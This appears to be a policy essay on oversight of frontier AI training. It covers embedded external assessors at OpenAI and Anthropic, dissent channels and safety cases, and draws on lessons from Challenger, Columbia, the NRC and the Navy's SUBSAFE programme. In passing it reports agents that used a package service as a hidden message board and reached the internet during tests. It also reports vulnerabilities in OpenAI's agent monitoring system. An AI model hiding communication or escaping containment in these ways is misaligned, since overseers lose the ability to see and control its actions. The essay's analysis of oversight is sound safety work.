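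Gyges is right that METR cannot do what a bank regulator does, but that criticism is about METR's authority more than its ability to detect problems. METR had no power over Anthropic in November either, and it still published its disagreement about the threshold and described what it had been unable to check. An evaluator without enforcement power can still inform the public, as long as the company keeps giving it access.

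### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described a narrower arrangement in which four organizations will each examine an agreed subject. Apollo Research is looking at whether models try to subvert their developers' control, METR at misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce at OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire at what happens inside models during training.

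Apollo Research and Transluce have different terms for their embedded work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the team's access is not "employee-like". Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

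OpenAI's protocols also require disclosure of conflicts of interest, set cooling-off periods and let the company ask for publication delays. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information. Apollo Research's agreement doesn't allow a finding to be redacted merely because it is unfavourable, and it lets Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read them. But assessors are embedded largely to find problems during development, and the public will not hear about the ones Transluce finds in unreleased models.

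The second restriction bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it would also have been an obstacle to publishing a warning before the July incident. If an assessor had heard over lunch in early June that agents were using a package service as a message board, the assessor would have needed to find a transcript or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing anything. Raising the matter internally would have been easier and, at that point, more useful.

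Mowshowitz approves of the four organizations but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other safety researchers. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. This may be a sign of Goodfire's independence or of how close the two companies are.

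Outsiders have found faults at OpenAI that its staff had not fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How these arrangements compare with what worked

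| Feature | Gujarat trial | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee |
| Who can end the access | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who repeats the work | Engineers, for a random sample | No routine repeat announced | No routine repeat announced |
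| Who sees the full findings | The regulator | Anthropic, with a redacted version for the public | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, with a redacted version for the public |

Refusing a fee removes the most obvious form of dependence, but both developers still choose their own reviewers. Neither has adopted random assignment, which would be hard while so few organizations can do the work, and neither has announced a rotation rule. OpenAI's pilots are too short for assessors to get too comfortable, but also too short for them to learn much about the systems. For Anthropic, familiarity may become a problem in a few years, and it is easier to agree on a time limit now than when a well-liked team is due to leave.

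Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have access without needing a developer's cooperation and to get their funding from elsewhere. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently of both the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. Only a law could give AI evaluators that independence, as federal rules do for the NRC's inspectors, but a contract could provide some of it. If a developer promised access for two years and could end it early only if its independent board members agreed, the evaluator would have less reason to fear losing access over a harsh report.

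The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors. It calls for outside auditors with secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with recognized standards. It defines four assurance levels so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper proposes the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

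The labels would help, because "independent evaluation" can now mean anything from reading one report to working on site for months, but they can't supply a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is young and companies make few claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor's verdict is then largely an opinion, and Cotra would rather the evidence were published so that other researchers can argue about it. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that some of the evidence has to stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it.

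The repeat checks used in Gujarat could address both concerns, since a second evaluator can see confidential evidence that the public cannot. Suppose METR sorted 200 suspicious transcripts and wrongly dismissed ten of them. A second organization that reread 40 of the 200, chosen at random, would have about a 90% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. It might make the same mistake, especially if both teams came from the same small circle, so the developer should choose a second evaluator with a different background. The first team would also know in advance that someone would check its work, which seems to have helped in both Gujarat and China.

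A developer could limit the experience lost to rotation by staggering it. If a six-person team served two-year terms and three members changed each year, half the team would always have at least a year's experience with the company's systems. Nobody has tested this with AI evaluators, and the right term may be longer than two years. The NRC's inspectors can serve up to seven years, but the reactors they inspect change much more slowly than AI models do.

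## Does a formal place for dissent change launch decisions?

Outside reviewers see only what a company shows them or what they think to ask for. The people who build and test a system often notice a problem first. A formal dissent channel requires somebody to record their objections, answer them and, if necessary, pass them to someone above their managers.

### The teleconference before Challenger

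On the evening of 27 January 1986, many people heard the objection to launching Challenger. Testimony collected by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how it was not passed on.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol, the booster contractor, warned managers at NASA's Marshall center that the cold could affect the O-rings. One Marshall manager took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, one level above Marshall. The Marshall manager's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided on his own not to tell Aldrich.

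The second call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would seal more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

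George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy, the booster manager, complained that Thiokol wanted to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch". Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior Thiokol manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching and did not poll the engineers.

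Lund told the Commission he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Feynman pointed out at the hearing that such a proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's six booster field joints held, so a claim that all the seals would fail would have been false.

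When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol manager signed and faxed it. Lund's earlier charts were also in writing, but no rule required anyone to send them to higher-level managers or respond to them.

Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. A written launch criterion on weather in the recovery area, though only advisory, required them to discuss this with him. No criterion covered joint temperature, so Mulloy saw no violation, no need for a waiver and no reason to mention the seals. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director that Thiokol's concern had been resolved, and he saw the signed fax.

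The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. That is easy to say after an accident, and he might have found the engineers' case as weak as Marshall did. But he would at least have had to give a reason for rejecting it.

### What would have kept the objection alive

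The Thiokol engineers needed a written objection, in their own words, attached to the launch papers. That night, officials higher up received only other people's summaries, which softened "Do not launch" to a concern, and then to a concern that Thiokol had resolved.

The dissenting engineers also needed a rule requiring Marshall to answer them. If Marshall had been required to explain in writing why 31°F was safe before going ahead, the burden of proof would have returned to those who wanted to launch, where it normally lay. Someone might then have noticed how little the cold-weather tests covered. Two had been done at 30°F, in a test device instead of a real joint.

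Escalation has to run outside the normal line of command because otherwise the manager who rejects an objection also decides whether anyone else hears it. Reinartz was in that position. He may have sincerely believed the matter was closed, which is why the decision to escalate should not have been his.

Protection from retaliation matters most for the people who might object next, because they see how earlier objectors were treated. After Boisjoly and Allan McDonald testified, Thiokol moved both of them away from their previous responsibilities. McDonald had been the company's senior representative at the launch site, and it gave him a senior role again only under pressure from Congress.

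Some channels for dissent also include a veto. Thiokol practically had one, since Hardy had said he would not launch over its objection. The company gave it up within half an hour, and the Commission concluded that it did so to accommodate a major customer. A veto moves the pressure to launch onto its holder, so it is most useful when the holder loses nothing by using it.

### How NASA handles dissent now

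NASA developed its present dissent process in response to the second shuttle accident. While Columbia was in orbit in 2003, the engineer Rodney Rocha wanted photographs of its damaged wing. He wrote an email calling management's refusal to request them wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges that in past mishaps people had technically sound views that decision-makers never heard, and tells managers to seek out disagreement.

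NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* says every team member has a fundamental responsibility to express their views to the decision-maker. In the original version of the process, a team member could agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or dissent. To dissent formally, a person must also think the issue is important enough for the next level of management to review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warns staff that a formal dissent "is a big deal". NASA records the dissent, and higher managers must resolve it.

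The middle option keeps the channel from filling up with minor complaints. It also gives someone who is worried but outnumbered an easy way to avoid pressing the objection, and most of the engineers in Thiokol's private discussion would probably have chosen it.

NASA's technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, help dissenters and have their own chain of command. If a technical authority and a programme manager disagree, the dispute moves up one level in both chains at once and can reach the head of the agency, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Under this arrangement, a Marshall manager could not have kept the O-ring dispute from going higher if a safety engineer had taken it up.

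The process made more difference to one shuttle launch than to another. At the readiness review for Discovery in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam might break off from certain fittings on the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men wrote their objections on the flight readiness certificate but did not fight the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

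In the second case, unlike the first, NASA delayed the launch. In November 2008 a piece broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas in a shuttle's fuel system. The readiness review for the next flight, in February 2009, lasted nearly 14 hours. Many engineers thought they did not yet understand the risk, and NASA waited until they had done more tests and analysis. The shuttle flew in March.

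Dissent delayed one launch and left the other on schedule, but in both cases the person making the decision knew who objected and why, which is a large improvement on 1986. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that Scolese and O'Connor were wrong. Neither case provides much evidence about how dissent from junior staff is treated. The objectors in 2006 held two of the most senior technical posts in the agency and were hard to ignore.

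Council papers from NASA (2018) list improving the dissent process among the decisions to be made. A later NASA memo changed the name from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent", because "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. The agency now expects any dissent about a programme to be based on data. This is close to the demand that defeated Boisjoly, who had seen black soot behind the seals of the coldest flight but had no measurements to prove what it meant. Missing data can be the best reason to delay a launch. A better rule would let a dissenter name a test that nobody has done, and would require the launch team either to do it or to explain why the launch is safe without it.

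In the same memo, NASA's management rejected a more harmful proposal from the team reviewing the process, which was to let each NASA center settle dissents at its own level. Management's reason was that people must be able to take a dissent up to the head of the agency. Under the proposal, Marshall could again have had the last word on an objection about its own boosters.

A process for dissent does not guarantee that people will work well together. Boeing's Starliner capsule had serious problems on its first crewed flight, in 2024, and its two astronauts came home on another spacecraft. NASA reported that investigators found leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns along with the hardware failures.

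### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The NRC has separate procedures for objecting before and after a decision. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a written non-concurrence explaining why. A manager has to respond in writing, and both texts go with the draft to the official who will sign it. The signer can still approve the document, but can't later claim to have been unaware of the objection.

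Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior official then decides the case, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. The employee can also ask the NRC to publish the case file. This procedure is slower, but it does not leave the judgement to the people who made the original decision.

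The best-known case is the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met its licence and should shut down until its owner could show otherwise. He filed a non-concurrence, and in 2013 a differing professional opinion. The review panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout. As the procedure promises, Peck got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, and the public can read the argument. The procedure can't settle whether that answer was right about the earthquake risk.

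Some staff have gone around the internal channels. In 2012 an electrical fault at the Byron plant in Illinois exposed a power supply weakness shared by most US reactors. Four years later, seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens, asking it to order plants to correct the weakness or shut down. Any member of the public can file such a petition, and doing so brings publicity. Their choice suggests they did not expect an internal filing to be enough.

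Staff may also not trust a dissent channel enough to use it. In a study the NRC published in 2018 on reprisal and fear of reprisal among its own staff, some employees reported that raising a differing view had hurt them. A few such reports can deter many people from using the channel. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how well a channel works, because a low count may mean that staff agree with decisions or that they are afraid to object.

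POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of US agencies, found few public cases in which a dissent channel led to a change of policy or even serious reconsideration. It distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The second kind exists mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical, including NASA and the NRC. The small number of successes is discouraging, but it probably understates the effect, because it leaves out cases where a manager changes a draft after hearing that someone is about to file a non-concurrence.

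### Assigned critics, sincere critics and imagined failures

An organization can also create dissent by assigning someone to argue against a plan, a technique called devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled laboratory experiments on business decisions. People who received an expert's recommendation with a critique of its assumptions made better decisions, on average, than people who received only the recommendation. A more elaborate method, in which the critic presents a complete alternative plan, showed no such clear advantage. Most participants were students working on invented cases, and none had already put a year of work and a large budget into the plan being criticized.

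Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view being argued. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. They may have treated the criticism as a performance and felt they had dealt with it.

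Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found much the same with employees and managers, who are more like the people in a launch review. Groups that agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and real disagreement reduced it more. In a 2006 study of 135 three-person groups, Schulz-Hardt and others found that disagreement helped groups choose the best job candidate even if nobody had preferred that candidate at first, so dissent can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong.

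An objector also doesn't need many allies. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. This bears on the silence that followed Reinartz's question on the call. If each participant had first sent in a private written vote, the engineers at Thiokol could have learned who else shared their doubts. The Commission found that at least some of their counterparts at Marshall did.

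In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, people who took an outcome as certain produced more reasons for it and more concrete ones, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein cited the experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 for a stronger claim, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

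Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 students who were evaluating a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. That helps if a team is overconfident, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

All of these methods take little time, and an hour-long premortem before a launch is easy to justify. But the experiments measured ideas, information-seeking, confidence and answers to set problems. None tested whether a company would delay a product it badly wanted to release.

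### OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026

During its September training pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for the safety case that a team should write before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

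OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines build disagreement into the process, according to 卜's account in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of the research division or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run alone.

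The assigned report is a form of devil's advocacy and has the weakness that Nemeth found. OpenAI could reduce this weakness by asking who already has doubts about the run and assigning the report to one of those people. Someone from another department is also in a better position to write a harsh report than a colleague from the same group, who will need the training team's goodwill later.

Before the July incident, a critic who asked OpenAI's researchers what had surprised them lately might have heard about the agents' message boards and included them in the report. The training team would then have answered before the run, when stopping was easy.

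Three vetoes are better than one only if the people who hold them judge separately. Suppose each leader has a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops the run is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

The figure could be little better than 40% if all three leaders rely on the same briefing, as the top tiers of NASA's readiness reviews did, and discuss it before deciding. OpenAI could have each leader write down a verdict before hearing the others.

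The three leaders also have different interests. The head of the division that wants the run is unlikely to veto it, and the head of safety is the most likely to. How much a veto by the head of safety matters depends on whether the chief executive can overrule it, who would find out if that happened, and what happened to the last person who used a veto.

Under the guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in performance reviews. This gives someone with power a personal reason to care. But if a leader's rating falls whenever an incident comes to light, it could also give the leader a reason to call incidents minor or to wish that staff would report fewer of them. The research on accountability favours judging people on how they reached a decision, so a leader who stopped a run over a problem that turned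 out to be harmless should get credit for stopping it.

The guidelines also require the affected training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. In May and June, the default was to let runs continue. The new rule alone would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert. OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts fits that case better.

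OpenAI is also supposed to activate a plan for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate that case, such as a new security flaw. A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would surely have included the claim that agents could not reach the internet. The team that saw them do so in late May would then have had grounds to demand a pause, without having to prove that the agents were dangerous.

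### Which parts are in force

The guidelines recommend that companies have the vetoes and the automatic pause. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to implement its recommendations and expected to keep revising them. 卜 also describes them as being implemented internally. OpenAI has not announced that the dissenting report or the individual vetoes are mandatory for every run, and it has not published an example of either.

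The technical controls are further along. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected. For research jobs, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI stated in the same November announcement that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

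The machinery understandably came first, because engineers can test a switch in an afternoon. Nobody will know whether the vetoes work until a senior leader wants to stop something expensive. A fast stop is also of little use if nobody feels free to order it. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and in the summer that order took weeks to come.

An objector at OpenAI may also be able to turn to the Safety and Security Committee. The guidelines would give internal oversight bodies such as this committee access to safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt releases. The campaign considers the July incident the most significant test of that arrangement so far. The committee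 can act on an objection only if the objection reaches it, and a rule that sent it every unresolved dissent would ensure this better than access to safety cases would.

### What Anthropic's staff can do

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out two routes for dissent. In the first, Anthropic asks staff for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence before it approves a Risk Report. The comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

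An objection therefore reaches people outside the line of command as staff submitted it, which did not happen at NASA in 1986. But it normally arrives after the decision, and nobody has to answer it. The reports also appear only every three to six months, so a model can launch between them. Anthropic would lose little by replying briefly in writing to each serious objection and sending the objection and reply to the board before approval.

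Anthropic's second route is for reporting possible breaches of the policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Some laws add protection for whistleblowers.

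These are strong terms for reporting a breach, but normalization of deviance mostly happens without one. Mulloy was right that no launch criterion had been violated on the night of 27 January. An engineer at Anthropic who thinks a permitted decision is a mistake has to rely on the first route, which has weaker protections.

| | NASA | NRC | OpenAI's guidelines | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who objects | Any team member who won't support a decision | Any employee | A colleague with the task of criticising the safety case | Staff who comment on a Risk Report or report a breach |
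| Who has to answer | The next level of management | A manager beforehand; a senior official, after a panel's review, afterwards | The training team | Nobody, for comments; the company investigates reported breaches |
| How far it can go | The head of the agency | The agency's top officials | Senior leaders, with access for a board-level committee | The board and the trust |
| Can one person stop the launch? | Not by dissenting | No | Yes, each senior reviewer | The policy gives no individual veto |

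OpenAI's design goes furthest on paper, because it requires a critical report even if everyone is content and gives individuals the power to stop a run. It lacks the feature that is strongest at NASA and the NRC, a way for people to raise concerns when nobody has asked them. The engineer who happens to see a message board is unlikely to be the colleague assigned to write the report. Anthropic has such a route for breaches and a weaker one for disagreements.

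### Can a channel tame its dissenters?

Critics argue that formal channels for dissent can make an organization more comfortable with a bad decision. James Thomson, a former White House official, described an example in a 1968 *Atlantic* essay on the Vietnam War. George Ball, a senior diplomat, opposed escalating the war, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. In Thomson's account, Ball felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had heard the other side, and the war went on. His colleagues could discount his objections because they knew in advance what he would say.

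The same could happen at an AI developer. A safety case looks more rigorous with a dissenting report attached, and by the tenth run the training team may have a standard reply to each of the usual criticisms. Staff who might have gone to the board or the press may decide that the report already covers their concern. Experiments with devil's advocates give some support to this fear, because people came away with more arguments for their own side.

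Yet people without a formal channel rarely dissent more boldly. Rocha had no formal process for dissent in 2003 and didn't send his email. Boisjoly and Thompson argued as hard as they could in a closed meeting, but the launch director never heard about it. Formal channels have at least made it harder for decision-makers to remain unaware of objections. In 2006, for example, Griffin had to overrule two senior colleagues openly and give his reasons. The evidence that formal channels change the decision itself is much weaker and comes mainly from individual cases. In the clearest of these, the 2009 shuttle delay, a manager's willingness to let the argument run for 14 hours mattered at least as much as the formal channel.

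A developer could test whether its dissent channel still affects launch decisions by recording, for each objection, whether the launch went ahead unchanged, went ahead with new conditions, was delayed or was stopped. If 40 dissenting reports in a row changed nothing, the safety cases may all have been sound, or leaders may have been ignoring the reports. The company could find out which by planting a serious flaw in a practice safety case and seeing whether the critic finds it and a leader uses the veto. It could also check which overruled objections later proved correct, including those where nothing bad happened.

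## Have whole programmes of such measures kept organizations safe over decades?

After a disaster, organizations usually adopt several remedies at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones work. NASA did so after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the US Navy after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and the American nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NASA's reforms had largely worn away by 2003, when it lost a second shuttle. The Navy and the nuclear industry kept their programmes going for decades, although people in both grew complacent at times.

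### How NASA's reforms wore away

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joints and fly again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), it also moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, to prevent the communication failures that had preceded the Challenger accident, and created a headquarters safety office. The Presidential Commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each center keep its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

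In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle's costs by 3% to 5% a year. Some people thought it had overreacted to Challenger and built up too many layers of inspection. Over the next decade the programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

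There were respectable arguments for the cuts. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organization, "without reducing safety". NASA's standing safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest against the loss of a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work.

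NASA went ahead and in 1996 handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. It also moved control of the programme back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this move restored the flawed structure from before Challenger, and he resigned when NASA overruled him. He later returned as NASA's safety chief and voted against the 2006 launch of Discovery.

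It is hard to say how much the budget cuts contributed to the loss of Columbia. A 1994 review had found that the early savings came mainly from efficiency, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave no simple answer. The cuts more clearly weakened NASA's internal checks. By 2003 the shuttle's programme manager had a safety staff of one. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the programmes they oversaw. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle programme and headquarters in safety decisions, so nobody was left to check that person's work.

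Schedule pressure also returned. The International Space Station was over budget, and NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would finish the station's core by launching a component called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. More than half the slides in the monthly briefings for NASA's head typically dealt with how many days of slack remained.

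### Foam becomes routine

The shuttle's specifications prohibited debris from coming off the critical area of the external fuel tank, because even a light impact could damage the heat-resistant tiles. Debris came off anyway on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, and staff had to replace more than 300 tiles. Cameras recorded foam coming off on 65 of the 79 shuttle flights for which pictures exist.

NASA had a serious warning in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. Debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis and left 707 marks on its surface. The commander later said that re-entry might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be behind the missing tile. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera during that flight, but when foam hit Columbia in 2003, managers declined to request pictures.

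In between, NASA gradually changed how it classified debris. At first it treated every known loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a thick piece near where the shuttle joined the tank, as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. In 1992 NASA began launching with some debris anomalies still open. After a flight that June, one office closed its anomaly by calling foam an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam was not a safety issue.

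In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit a booster. It was the first known loss of foam from that ramp that managers did not class as an anomaly. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by early December, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

At the readiness review for the next launch, the tank's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage and that the ramp's design had not changed. The second claim was false. The headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in ten flights was

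1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The 99% figure came from the office that NASA had created after Challenger to provide an independent view of safety.

Before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle had flown 87 times since Challenger without a loss. Even that record was compatible with losing one shuttle in every 30 flights, by the same calculation that gave a 12% ceiling on the loss rate after 24 flights.

The board concluded that the old habits had returned, including too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure, and it described the foam decisions as normalization of deviance. This is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. But the records of budgets, deadlines and foam do not depend on her theory, and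 they show that NASA dismantled its own reforms.

### The Navy's submarine safety programme

Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause. It believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water caused electrical faults that shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

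Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, which was as many as they could test without delaying the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. The admiral then responsible for its technical requirements told Congress that SUBSAFE has only two aims, to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the crew can recover if water gets in (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Fifty years after the sinking, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) still described the programme's purpose in almost the same terms.

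For each submarine, the Navy identifies which structures and systems matter to those two aims. Any work on them must produce "objective quality evidence", such as a signed weld record or a pressure test result. Without this evidence, the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair must document the work and show that the system again meets the standard.

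Three separate offices share authority. A programme manager manages cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and approves waivers, and a safety office runs audits. The programme manager presents the evidence for certification in front of the other two, and any of the three can halt the process until someone resolves a problem. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, and most of the shuttle's critical parts were flying on waivers.

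SUBSAFE's auditors examine each submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They also periodically audit the organizations that do the work, including the Navy's own headquarters.

Every year, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Their training also covers the Challenger accident. The Navy's separate reactor programme had taught more than 5,000 people about it by 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA, by contrast, did not use its own accidents to train new engineers. NASA had begun comparing its practices with the Navy's in August 2002, five months before Columbia's last launch.

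### The Scorpion exception

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. SUBSAFE had begun five years earlier, but the Navy had not yet certified Scorpion under the programme. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

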